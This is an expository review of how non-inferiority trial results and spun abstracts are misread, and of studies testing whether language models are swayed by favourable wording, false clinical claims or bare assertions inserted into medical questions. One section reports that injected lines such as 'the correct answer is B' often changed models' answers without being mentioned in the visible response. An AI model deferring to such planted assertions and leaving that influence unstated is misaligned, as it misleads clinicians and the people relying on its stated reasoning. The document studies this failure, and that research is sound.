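With a non-inferiority margin of 1.25, a hazard ratio whose confidence interval is 1.05–1.20 makes a new treatment both statistically worse than the control and non-inferior to it, though the two labels seem contradictory. The data are compatible with an event rate 5% to 20% higher on the new treatment, so they count against both equal rates and a 25% increase. An interval this narrow takes nearly 3,500 events, so only a large trial can produce it.

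First10EM, an emergency medicine blog, cites a review of 182 non-inferiority trials in which, about 12% of the time, the new treatment was statistically worse but the recommended conclusion was still "noninferior". The blog suggests that investigators instead describe the new treatment as "up to but no more than x% worse", which would be much harder to misread.

A non-inferior result can also leave the direction and size of an effect uncertain. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, describes an invented trial of 400 patients with a hazard ratio of 0.78 and an interval of 0.52 to 1.18. He classes it as inconclusive because the data fit anything from a large benefit to an 18% higher event rate. With a margin of 1.25, the same trial would show non-inferiority, because the upper limit of 1.18 is below the margin and the test only checks whether the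 possible loss is small enough to accept.

### A trial measured in percentage points

CAP-IT tested shorter courses and lower doses of amoxicillin in young children with pneumonia. The harmful event was needing another antibiotic for a respiratory infection within four weeks. The trial's protocol, *Efficacy, safety and impact on antimicrobial resistance of duration and dose*, set a non-inferiority margin of 8 percentage points and assumed that 15% of children would have the event.

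In the comparison of three days of treatment with seven, 12.5% of children in each group needed another antibiotic, a difference of 0.1 points before rounding. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting fake audio that uses CAP-IT as a statistical example, gives the 90% interval as −3.8 to 3.9 points. The CAP-IT investigators reported a one-sided 95% interval with the same upper limit, which is equivalent for this purpose. Since 3.9 is well below the 8-point margin, three days of treatment were non-inferior. A two-sided 95% interval would have reached about 4.7 and led to the same conclusion.

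The choice of scale matters more here. With about 395 children in each group, the same data give a risk ratio with an upper limit of roughly 1.37, so CAP-IT would not have shown non-inferiority with a risk-ratio margin of 1.25. An absolute margin can be very permissive when the event is uncommon. *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales* gives the example of a 15-percentage-point margin with a 10% event rate, where a treatment could raise the rate to 25%, a relative increase of 150%, and still be declared non-inferior.

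Which confidence limit to check also depends on the outcome. CAP-IT counted a harmful event, so its investigators checked the upper limit. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, instead require the lower limit to lie above the margin, which is correct when a higher figure means a better result. A reader who applies the same rule to both kinds of trial will misread one of them.

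### Claiming non-inferiority without a margin

When a superiority trial fails, researchers sometimes claim non-inferiority without specifying a margin, as in the Osborne abstract's phrase "at least as effective as". Whether such a claim holds depends on the margin. Osborne's interval of 0.74 to 1.14 shows non-inferiority under a margin of 1.25 but is inconclusive under a margin of 1.10.

Neither margin would be unusual. *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 52 cancer trials that had failed to show non-inferiority. Of the 35 that used a hazard ratio, 10 had a margin below 1.25 and 5 had one of 1.5 or more. Anyone who chooses a margin after seeing an upper limit of 1.14 can therefore get whichever verdict they prefer and cite other trials to defend it.

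Rajendrabose, Collet and colleagues (2024), in *Some superiority trials with nonsignificant results published in high impact factor journals*, examined 147 trials published in 2021 that compared two active treatments and found no significant difference. In 19 of them (12.9%), the new treatment had an advantage, such as safety or convenience, that would have suited a non-inferiority design. One of these trials compared spinal with general anaesthesia for hip surgery.

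The conclusions contained spin in 11 of those 19 reports (57.9%), compared with 24 of the other 128 (18.8%). Part of that gap arises because Rajendrabose and colleagues selected the 19 trials for treatments that had other advantages, and counted recommending a treatment for such advantages as spin. Their survey of investigators is more informative. Of the 14 who replied, 3 had considered a non-inferiority design and only 2 could propose a margin.

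Some researchers do not set a margin even when they aim to show non-inferiority. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, an older review of such trials, found seven articles that claimed non-inferiority because they had tested for a difference and not found one. Four of the seven had not set a margin.

*Methodological standards in non-inferiority AIDS trials* lists five HIV trials that claimed non-inferiority even though the confidence interval extended past the margin they had set. In one, the margin was 10 points and the upper limit was 10.3. In another, the margin was 12 and the upper limit was 14.3, yet the abstract described the drug as equivalent to the comparator.

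*The evolving role of placebo in non-inferiority trials*, a review, discusses a more recent case, a comparison of the heart drug bisoprolol with placebo. The margin was a difference of −1.38, with lower values worse for bisoprolol. The investigators reported a difference of −0.41 with an interval of −1.67 to 2.49 and concluded that bisoprolol was non-inferior, although −1.67 is beyond the margin. The review suggests the report may contain a typing error, because the interval is not symmetrical around the estimate. It is exactly symmetrical around +0.41, so the minus sign is probably the mistake. Correcting it would reverse which treatment looked better, but the claim of non-inferiority would still be unsupported. A figure showing the interval and the margin together would have made such a problem easy to see, but fewer than a quarter of the studies in the review had one.

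Spin seems at least as common in failed non-inferiority trials as in failed superiority trials. Ito and colleagues found it in 39 of the 52 reports they examined (75%), and in the abstract's conclusions in 33. In 8 abstracts, the conclusions recommended the treatment without mentioning that the trial had failed to show non-inferiority. Six claimed a benefit based on safety alone. Better safety is often the reason for running such a trial, but it cannot make up for a failed test of efficacy when the margin is already the largest acceptable loss of efficacy.

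### Checking when the margin was fixed

A reader who finds a margin in a published report needs to know whether it was set before the results were known. Public trial registries could show this, but they rarely do. Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, audited 266 non-inferiority trials that finished collecting primary endpoint data between 2010 and 2015. Only 8 (3.0%) had a margin in the trial record at registration. Another 31 had one added later, 20 of them after primary endpoint data collection had ended, and the other 227 records never included one. Of 327 trials registered in 2022 and 2023, only 9.2% had a margin in the record at registration.

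Published reports gave the margin much more often, in 196 of 208 cases (94.2%), though only 86 justified it. This does not show that investigators routinely change their margins, and the two margins matched in the five trials that gave one both at registration and in the published report. Reinaud and colleagues did not search trial protocols, which may contain margins that the registry lacks. CAP-IT's margin, for example, is in its published protocol. But a model given only the article, or only the article and the registry entry, usually cannot confirm that the margin was set in advance.

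### What researchers have tested

No published study appears to have tested whether language models can judge non-inferiority from a confidence interval and a margin, or whether they make the misreadings of hazard ratios described above. How well models handle these results is therefore unknown, and it can't be inferred from the experiments with p-values, because a non-inferiority margin, unlike p = 0.05, is a sharp boundary. A model that tends to rely on cut-offs might apply the margin correctly, or it might compare the interval with 1 instead.

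In the closest test, reported in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether cancer trials had met their primary endpoints. Each model received the titles and abstracts of 250 trials and had to answer with one word, "positive" or "negative". All three were right 96% to 97% of the time.

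To check that the models weren't remembering famous trials, the researchers rewrote the abstracts to reverse whether each trial succeeded. The models followed the altered text in 96% to 99% of cases. When the researchers added the original article's identifier, which pointed to the real result, accuracy was still 95% to 99%. With the identifier alone, accuracy was 63% to 67%, not far above the 58% that a model would score by always answering "positive".

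A model could have achieved these high scores without interpreting a single hazard ratio. The researchers changed the results and conclusions of every abstract together, mainly by reversing the sentences about whether the trial had met its endpoint or reached significance, so the wording still agreed with the reported result. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on the altered abstracts (99%) than on the real ones (96%), perhaps because the edited sentences were more explicit.

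Some of the 250 trials have a non-inferiority design, but Windisch and colleagues give one accuracy figure for the whole set. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment on the same trials, in which GPT-o1 wrongly called two non-inferiority trials positive when it saw only the conclusions. In both, the old treatment had done better, and the model had apparently taken it for the new one. It classified both trials correctly once it had the full abstract. Two trials are too few to estimate an error rate, but the p-value tests could not have revealed this kind of mistake about which treatment did better.

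Data extraction is easier than interpretation, since a model only has to find the right figures and copy them. *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-4 did better than smaller open models on binary outcomes. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, ChatGPT-4o extracted 81.6% of background details without error but only 64.4% of outcome data. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* also reports lower accuracy for numbers than for text. These models are now old, and the published accuracy figures do not separate hazard ratios from other outcomes. Even perfect extraction would not show whether a model could correctly compare an upper confidence limit of 1.20 with a non-inferiority margin.

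Researchers could build a direct test from the five intervals in the table above without much difficulty. They could keep an interval fixed and change the margin to see whether the model's verdict changed when it should, stating the margin first beside the result and then several paragraphs earlier. Adding "at least as effective" to half the copies would show whether the model follows the wording when it conflicts with the numbers.

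## What happens when an abstract is written to favour the treatment

A model that reads statistics well can still make mistakes when an abstract's wording favours the treatment more than the results do. In the most direct test of this, Yun and colleagues gave 22 language models the 30 pairs of spun and neutral cancer abstracts from the 2014 experiment with clinicians, with the treatment names still masked.

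### The experiment with 22 models

Seven of the models were proprietary: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Flash 8B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. Eight were general-purpose models that anyone can download, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. The other seven were downloadable models specialised for medicine: AlpaCare, BioMedGPT, BioMistral, and two sizes each of Med42 and OpenBioLLM.

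The researchers gave each model one abstract and one question at a time, using the five questions that the clinicians had answered in 2014. They acknowledged in the prompt that a doctor would normally need the full article, asked for a score from 0 to 10 and told the model not to explain it. They turned off random variation in the answers, so each model gave one score per abstract and question.

The average spin effect was 3.38 points, against 0.71 for the clinicians. The other questions also produced larger shifts in the models' scores than in the clinicians', except for rigour, where the two groups moved in opposite directions:

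| Spun minus neutral | Clinicians | All 22 models | Proprietary | Open, general | Open, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to patients | 0.71 | 3.38 | 3.09 | 3.61 | 3.41 |
| Rigour of the methods | −0.59 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Importance of the study | −0.38 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.02 |
| Interest in the full article | 0.77 | 2.21 | 2.81 | 2.31 | 1.48 |
| Interest in another trial | 0.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 | 2.62 | 3.03 |

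The most revealing result may be that spin lowered the clinicians' ratings of a trial's rigour but slightly raised the models' ratings. Spin affected the models specialised for medicine about as much as it affected the other models.

To estimate the effect for each model separately, the researchers fitted a linear regression:

$$\text{benefit score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{spin}$$

Here spin is 1 for a spun version and 0 for a neutral one. With a single yes-or-no predictor, $\beta_0$ is the model's mean score for neutral versions and $\beta_1$ is its spin effect, so the regression adds only a confidence interval. The regression also ignores the pairing of spun and neutral versions. Some trials look more promising than others in both versions, and analysing the differences within pairs would have removed that variation and probably given narrower intervals.

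The spin effect ranged from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B, with 17 of the 22 models between 2.2 and 4.4. The median was 3.1, so the average was not due to a few extreme models. But each model's estimate rests on only 60 scores. If the scores for each version had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval would extend one point either side of the estimate, so models that differ by half a point are too close to rank reliably.

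BioMedGPT is the only model whose spin effect falls inside the clinicians' interval, which ran from 0.07 to 1.35. This is poor evidence that it resists spin, because a model that takes in very little of the text will also show a small spin effect. BioMedGPT sometimes failed to produce a valid score, and it did no better than chance when asked whether an abstract contained spin.

Larger models were not consistently less affected by favourable wording. Llama 3, Med42 and OpenBioLLM were each tested with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and in all three the larger version shifted more. The shift was 4.40 for the larger version and 2.20 for the smaller in Llama 3, 4.83 and 2.97 in Med42, and 4.40 and 2.74 in OpenBioLLM. In the Llama 2 family, the smallest model shifted more than the largest (3.50 versus 2.69).

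### Detecting spin and resisting it

To check whether the models had failed to notice the spin, Yun and colleagues explained what spin is, gave two examples (stressing a secondary outcome or a subgroup) and asked the models whether each abstract contained it. Half of the abstracts did, so guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 67%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%, or 58 of the 60 abstracts.

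Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet still rated the treatments 2.50 points higher when it read the spun versions. Other models show how little the two abilities had to do with each other:

| Model | Detection accuracy | Spin effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 85% | 3.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 83% | 3.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83% | 2.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83% | 4.40 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 83% | 4.40 |
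| GPT-4o | 78% | 3.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73% | 2.50 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 68% | 6.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57% | 2.97 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 3.90 |
| BioMistral 7B | 52% | 1.67 |

Only the first six models in the table scored above 80% on detection. Their average spin effect was 3.36 points, compared with 3.39 for the other 16. Across all 22 models, detection accuracy and spin effect were almost uncorrelated (correlation of about 0.07).

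One reason may be that the models did not use the skill unless the prompt called for it. The prompt that asked for a benefit score never mentioned spin. The models that Pradhan and Goley tested behaved similarly, since they could recognise an impossible confidence interval when reviewing a claim but mostly let it pass when their task was to produce an estimate. (Prompts that mention spin do shrink the effect.)

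The detection test may also be easier than it looks. The neutral versions were all written to the same rules and tend to sound alike. The neutral conclusions of both the Osborne abstract and a cervical screening abstract discussed below contain the phrase "was not more effective than". A model could tell the two kinds of abstract apart by their tone, without comparing a sentence with a hazard ratio. In that case, a score of 97% would show that the model is good at recognising promotional prose, and it would be less surprising that the same model misjudged the treatment.

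A reader who spots spin still has to decide how much to allow for it. Of the 22 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rigour scores were the least favourable to the spun abstracts. Like the clinicians, it may have distrusted these abstracts and still rated their treatments more highly.

Other studies confirm that models can detect spin, but they do not test whether it misleads them. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a model classified 60 abstracts already known to contain spin or not, four times each, and was right in 230 of 240 cases (95.8%). In all ten errors, it reported spin where there was none. It then found possible or probable spin in 296 of 663 psychiatric abstracts (44.6%).

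Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell if two outcomes are the same, a narrower skill that tone cannot help with. Readers need it to catch outcome switching, where investigators quietly replace the primary endpoint named in advance with another outcome in the results. "Glycaemic control" matches a blood sugar measure called log HbA1c, for example, but "systolic BP" covers only part of "blood pressure". A majority vote of three small models (OLMo 7B, Mistral 7B and BioMistral 7B) was right for 90% of 2,496 such pairs, but most of the pairs did not match, so always answering "different" would have scored 79%. Older language models trained specifically for this task did better.

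### Whether the two versions contain the same information

A diagram at the start of the paper by Yun and colleagues labels the spun and neutral abstracts "same results". The abstracts describe the same trials, but they do not always report the same numbers, as the Osborne pair shows.

The difference is greater in the cervical screening pair. The trial tested whether adding a new technique to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, would help doctors find more precancerous changes. The spun version reports the true-positive rate only for women whose earlier test had been mildly abnormal. That rate was 14.4% with the technique and 11.4% without it (p = 0.035, one-sided). The neutral version reports the overall rate, which was 21.8% with the technique and 19.9% without it (p = 0.143). GPT-4o Mini gave the treatment a benefit score of 7 after reading the spun version and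 3 after reading the neutral one.

Some of that gap is reasonable, because the spun version contains stronger evidence. Its p-value of 0.035 is one-sided, which means it counts only differences in the expected direction and is half the usual two-sided value of 0.07. The counts in the neutral version (238 of 1,090 women against 218 of 1,096) show that its 0.143 is also one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.29. Neither result would be significant by the usual two-sided convention, but a reader who compares 0.035 with 0.05 would think the spun version's result was.

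With a flat prior, the chance that the new technique is better is 1 minus the one-sided p-value:

$$1 - 0.035 = 96.5\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.143 = 85.7\%$$

If a benefit score were this chance on a scale of 0 to 10, the two scores should differ by about 1.1 points. A reader who knew that subgroup results often fail to hold up would expect a smaller difference. A reader who cared about the size of the improvement might expect a somewhat larger one, since the subgroup gained 3 percentage points and the whole group about 2. GPT-4o Mini's scores differed by 4 points, which is hard to explain by the numbers alone. The numbers account for some of the difference in this pair, but the wording probably accounts for much of it.

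No one has made this calculation for all 30 pairs, so the share of the 3.38 points that comes from differences in the reported numbers is unknown. The problem is hard to avoid with this design, because selective reporting is one of the main kinds of spin and a researcher can only undo it by changing which results appear. The experiment is therefore good evidence on whether a model would rate a treatment lower if the investigators had written a fairer abstract, but weaker evidence on whether models give more weight to words than to numbers.

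However, the clinicians read the same pairs of abstracts, including the extra evidence in the spun versions, and their scores moved by only 0.71 points. Differences in the numbers between versions can explain the gap between models and clinicians only if the clinicians paid too little attention to the numbers.

### A second set of abstracts

The first set is small and covers only cancer. In a later version of the paper, the researchers added 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, in which earlier audits had found spin. This time GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions, following the instructions the human rewriter had used in 2014, and the researchers corrected stray formatting differences by hand.

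The average spin effect fell to 1.99 points. The effect was still above the clinicians' 0.71 in 21 of the 22 models, but no clinicians rated these abstracts, so this is only a rough comparison. Average detection accuracy also fell, from 67% to 60%. GPT-4o Mini was the most accurate, at 77%.

The researchers attribute the smaller effect to using a model as the rewriter. GPT-4o had misclassified 22% of the abstracts in the first detection test, so it may well have left some of the spin in place. That would make the two versions of each abstract more alike and so lower the spin effect and the detection scores, both of which fell.

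But the second set may also be a cleaner test of wording. The researchers left out abstracts whose only fault was selective reporting, and GPT-4o rewrote each abstract rather than summarising the trial afresh, so it could not easily restore results that the investigators had omitted. The human rewriter had restored such results in the Osborne abstract. If different numbers produced part of the original 3.38-point effect, the effect should shrink when the two versions report more similar numbers. On this reading, 1.99 points is closer to the effect of wording alone, and the first experiment overstated it.

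The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and there are others. The spin in the new abstracts may have been milder. The description of the second set also does not mention masking the treatments' names. If the names were visible, a model that recognised a drug might rely on what it learned about the drug in training, which would make its two scores more similar.

The order of the models also changed. AlpaCare 7B and OLMo 2 13B had the largest effects in the first set, while Med42 70B and OLMo 2 7B had the largest in the second. The general finding that spin raises these models' scores held when the specialty and rewriter changed, but the ranking of individual models did not, so it isn't a sound basis for choosing a model.

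### What a benefit score measures

The main question asks whether treatment A "would be beneficial to patients", on a scale from very unlikely to very likely, but doesn't say what to compare it with. Fulvestrant was tested against anastrozole, an effective drug, and a treatment that works about as well as an effective drug does benefit patients. A reader who gives fulvestrant 7 out of 10 after reading the neutral version is therefore not necessarily wrong, though 3 could also be a reasonable answer if the question is taken to mean "more beneficial than the comparator".

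Wording can influence which of these questions a reader answers. The spun Osborne abstract presents fulvestrant as "an additional treatment option", which points readers to the first question. The neutral version says only that the drug was not more effective, which points them to the second. A model could understand the hazard ratio correctly in both cases and still give different scores.

None of the abstracts has a correct score, so the experiment cannot show that a model was wrong about a particular treatment. It can show that a model's scores are inconsistent. That is a fault when the evidence is the same, but partly justified when the evidence differs. A spin effect of zero does not prove good judgement either, because a model that gave every treatment 9 out of 10 would also achieve it.

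The comparison with clinicians has a similar weakness. The clinicians' interval implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so spin moved them by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A reader who usually scores disappointing trials 3 and promising ones 7 will show a larger difference in points than one who stays near the low end of the scale, even if both have drawn the same conclusion. The ratio of 3.38 to 0.71 therefore does not mean that models are five times as susceptible to spin as cancer specialists.

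The two groups also worked under different conditions. Each clinician rated one abstract and could take time over it. The models had to answer with only a number, and none of the 22 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. Clinicians might also have shown a larger effect if they had been asked for an instant reaction.

There is very little evidence on how spin affects human readers. Chiu and colleagues found 35 reports on spin in medical research. Only two examined its effect on readers, and only one of those, the 2014 trial, randomized readers to different versions. Boutron and colleagues found effects of 1.7 to 2.3 points for patients and caregivers reading health news. The models' average of 1.99 on the second set of abstracts falls within that range, and their 3.38 on the first set is well above it. The comparison is rough, but the 2024 models seem to respond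 to spin more like lay readers than like oncologists.

### Whether newer models are less affected

All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on models released since late 2025. A repeat would cost little, since the materials are public and 60 abstracts with five questions each make only 300 short prompts per model. However, because the materials are public, newer models may have been trained on the abstracts and the paper about them.

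The older results show no consistent trend to extrapolate from. GPT-4o had a smaller spin effect than GPT-3.5 (3.13 versus 3.90), but Llama 3 70B had a larger one than Llama 2 70B (4.40 versus 2.69).

The most encouraging evidence comes from a test by Windisch and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether 250 cancer trials had met their primary endpoints. Of the 104 trials that had not, the models wrongly called only about two to four positive. Windisch and colleagues did not record which abstracts contained spin, but audits have found it in about half of the abstracts of trials that missed their primary endpoints. If that rate holds here, around 50 of the 104 abstracts contained spin, and the models misjudged at most four of them.

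On the altered abstracts, Claude Opus 4.5 was also more likely to miss a benefit than to report one that wasn't there. When the researchers rewrote a successful trial as a failure, its answer matched the new result 99% of the time, compared with 92% when they rewrote a failure as a success. Leftover details from the original abstracts might explain some of the difference, but nothing suggests that the model was biased towards finding that a treatment worked.

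However, a model could correctly label a trial that missed its endpoint "negative" and still give the treatment a higher benefit score than it would after reading a neutral version of the abstract. Many spun abstracts admit the non-significant result and then emphasise something more favourable. Windisch and colleagues asked a question with a right answer, so their results are easier to interpret than benefit scores, but the question is also easier to answer.

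Newer models are still sensitive to how evidence is presented. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, the same trial abstracts with a positively or negatively worded question, such as whether a treatment works or does not work. Two answers to the positive question pointed in the same direction 76.2% of the time. When one question was positive and the other negative, agreement fell to 72.0%, with a drop in every model. This test slanted the question rather than the abstract, and the effect was small compared with the inconsistency between two answers to the same question.

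*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested still newer models on logic puzzles in which no answer could satisfy every constraint. One answer satisfied the most constraints, while another satisfied fewer but fitted what a biologist would expect. When the constraints were stated directly, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best-supported answer in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. When the constraints were rewritten as reports from different laboratories, Claude Opus 5 often preferred the biologically expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol was less sensitive to the rewriting, and its changes were not statistically significant. This bias came from the models' expectations rather than from promotional writing, but a similar bias could arise when an abstract describes a plausible new drug in hopeful terms.

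Slanted wording also shifts models' ratings outside medicine. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the framing of Chinese news headlines changed how severe and how misleading four model families judged them to be. Giving the models the body of the article substantially reduced the bias in their severity ratings. An abstract contains far more information than a headline, so spin in an abstract might have a smaller effect.

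The spin effect may well have shrunk, since the newer models rarely mistake a failed trial for a successful one and many can reason before they answer. But none of these studies compared a newer model's benefit scores for spun and neutral abstracts of the same trial, so there is no newer figure to set against the 3.38 points measured on 2024 models.

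## Which statements sway a model: conclusions, bare assertions and the user's wishes

The experiment with 30 pairs of abstracts cannot show whether the authors' conclusion, the choice of results or the general tone raised the models' scores. Other researchers have varied one kind of statement at a time, but most used exam questions, invented cases or raw data rather than trial abstracts, so their evidence is indirect.

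### The authors' conclusion

Koechli and colleagues asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary endpoint. They first showed the models only the abstract's conclusion, then added the rest of the abstract in stages. The last two columns below show how many of the 104 failed trials each model called successful. These counts were calculated from the published precision and recall, so they could be off by one.

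| Model | Accuracy, conclusion only | Accuracy, methods and conclusion | Accuracy, title and full abstract | Failures called successes, conclusion only | Failures called successes, full abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 90% | 90% | 22 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 90% | 93% | 13 | 5 |
| o1 | 92% | 95% | 97% | 12 | 3 |

Given the full abstract, o1 correctly classified 10 of the 12 failed trials it had called successes from the conclusion alone. In 6 of those 10, the conclusion didn't mention the primary endpoint. One conclusion reported an improvement in a subgroup, and another listed improved secondary outcomes alongside the unimproved primary one without distinguishing them. The other two were the non-inferiority trials in which o1 had confused the old treatment with the new one. Koechli and colleagues also looked at 10 failed trials that o1 had classified correctly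 from the conclusion, and 7 of those conclusions made the failure clear.

These errors do not show that o1 trusted the authors too much, because it had to answer "positive" or "negative" and could only guess when a conclusion left out the primary endpoint. Three of the five points it gained came from adding the methods section, which contains no results but identifies the primary outcome and the control treatment. o1 also got those 10 trials right when it read the full abstracts, which still included the misleading conclusions. So when a question had a definite answer, o1 usually followed the results.

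Conclusions and abstracts also tend to state findings more strongly than the rest of an article. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used GPT-OSS 120B to rate about 14,000 articles from eight journals published by MDPI. The model rated how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusion each claimed the main result, on a scale from 1 to 10. The discussion had the lowest average rating in six of the journals, all except the humanities and social science ones. The abstract had the highest average rating in some journals, including the healthcare journal.

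Thelwall gave the model the whole article for these ratings, and so did not test whether a model that sees only the abstract becomes overconfident. The ratings do suggest that such a model would miss the most cautious account of the findings, which matters because many articles are behind paywalls.

### Invented evidence and bare assertions

An abstract usually contains some figures that a reader can check the conclusion against. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to a false statement when they have only their own knowledge to check it against. The researchers added a sentence supporting a particular wrong answer to each of 10,932 medical questions. They tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3.6-27B and MedGemma 27B.

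Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the questions that a model had originally answered correctly, it got 51.5% wrong once the false sentence was there. The source of the sentence made a large difference:

| Apparent source of the false sentence | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Guideline, discharge note or other official source | 69.5% |
| No source given | 65.2% |
| The patient | 18.5% |

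A claim from an official source swayed models only about four points more than an unattributed one. Models gave less weight to what patients said, and that difference was larger.

False claims that invented an exception to a rule, such as a made-up contraindication, overturned 64.1% of correct answers, and false numerical thresholds overturned 60.9%. Striking but irrelevant details overturned only 20.9%, but most of those came from patients, which probably explains much of the gap. Of these types, false thresholds are the most relevant to reading statistics. One example was that revised guidelines had cut the minimum length of a manic episode to five days, when the usual criterion is a week. An invented guideline endorsing a generous non-inferiority margin might mislead a model in the same way, but nobody seems to have tested this.

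More reasoning did not reliably help. It lowered the share of correct answers lost from 39.6% to 36.1% in GPT-5.4 and from 42.6% to 39.9% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it raised that share from 61.7% to 65.0% in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.5% to 54.0% in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Some of this deference is defensible. Guidelines change after a model's training ends, and a doctor who read about a new threshold in an official document might well follow it. Clinical reviewers also checked a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer was still clearly correct after the sentence was added in only 84.3% of cases, so a few of the "lost" answers may have been reasonable.

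Zhou and colleagues also ran a version in which the model saw a true statement supporting the right answer alongside false statements supporting all the wrong ones. This is closer to a spun abstract, where accurate figures accompany a misleading sentence. Average accuracy returned to 70.5%, and models lost only 18.7% of their correct answers. The stronger commercial models lost fewer than 10%, while the worst open model lost 52.0%.

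A false clinical claim at least gives the model a reason for the wrong answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested whether the reason matters. They used 8,627 of the same questions and compared each false claim with a bare assertion from the same kind of source, such as "The clinical guideline states that the correct answer is B." Both pointed to the same wrong option. The table shows how often each model chose that option:

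| Model | Nothing added | False clinical claim | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

The bare assertion did more harm in every model, and the gap was widest in GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three. Chance variation cannot explain results this large. When Linzmayer and Elhadad repeatedly asked the DeepSeek model questions with nothing added, an initially correct answer changed to the targeted wrong one only 5.2% of the time.

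One possible explanation is that a model can check a clinical claim against medical information from its training, but "the correct answer is B" contains no clinical claim to check. In an exam question, such a sentence also looks like a note from the examiner. GPT-5.4's results fit this explanation. The assertion raised the rate at which it chose the wrong option by 71 points when attributed to an authority, 53 points when given no source, and only 4 points when attributed to the patient.

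The assertion was also harder for a reader to notice from the model's answer. On the 1,153 questions that Linzmayer and Elhadad examined, GPT-5.4's visible answer did not mention the assertion 87% of the time, compared with 52% for the false clinical claim. GPT-5.4 adopted the asserted answer in 61% of the cases where it did not mention the assertion, but adopted the wrong answer in only 2% of the cases where it did not mention the clinical claim.

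Models can still respond to the quality of evidence. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) added misleading findings to 318 diagnostic cases in weaker and stronger versions, matched in type and format. The stronger findings shifted the models further towards the wrong diagnosis and reduced final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points.

A phrase such as "as effective as" in an abstract resembles a bare assertion, and a favorable subgroup result resembles selective evidence. The comparison is limited because Linzmayer and Elhadad's models were not given a hazard ratio that contradicted the assertion.

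### Trusting a false document

A model can also go wrong by reading a document exactly as written. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) started with 203 questions that Cochrane reviews had answered using randomized trials. Each asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The researchers then replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trial reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance, and changed nothing else. The resulting dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 altered cases.

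The nine models included GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. They were allowed to answer "uncertain", and without the trial reports they did so more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Once they had the reports, they mostly gave the answer that the original trial supported, even when the treatment had been changed to mustard gas. Telling the models to be sceptical helped little, and no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was then 13 or more percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones.

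One response outlined a plan to subtract the percentage of patients who had started HIV treatment in the standard arm from the percentage in the "ladder" arm, which is the right arithmetic for the document the model had. Another suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat material, possibly one that the body can absorb. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses showed no sign that anything was wrong.

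Accepting the ladder trial is a different failure from being swayed by spin, because the model follows the reported results too faithfully instead of departing from them. Windisch and colleagues counted the same behaviour as a success when they reversed the results of real cancer trials, because they wanted to know whether models were reading the altered text. Training a model to rely more on its own knowledge might stop it from accepting the ladder trial, but could also lead it to disbelieve a surprising result from a real trial.

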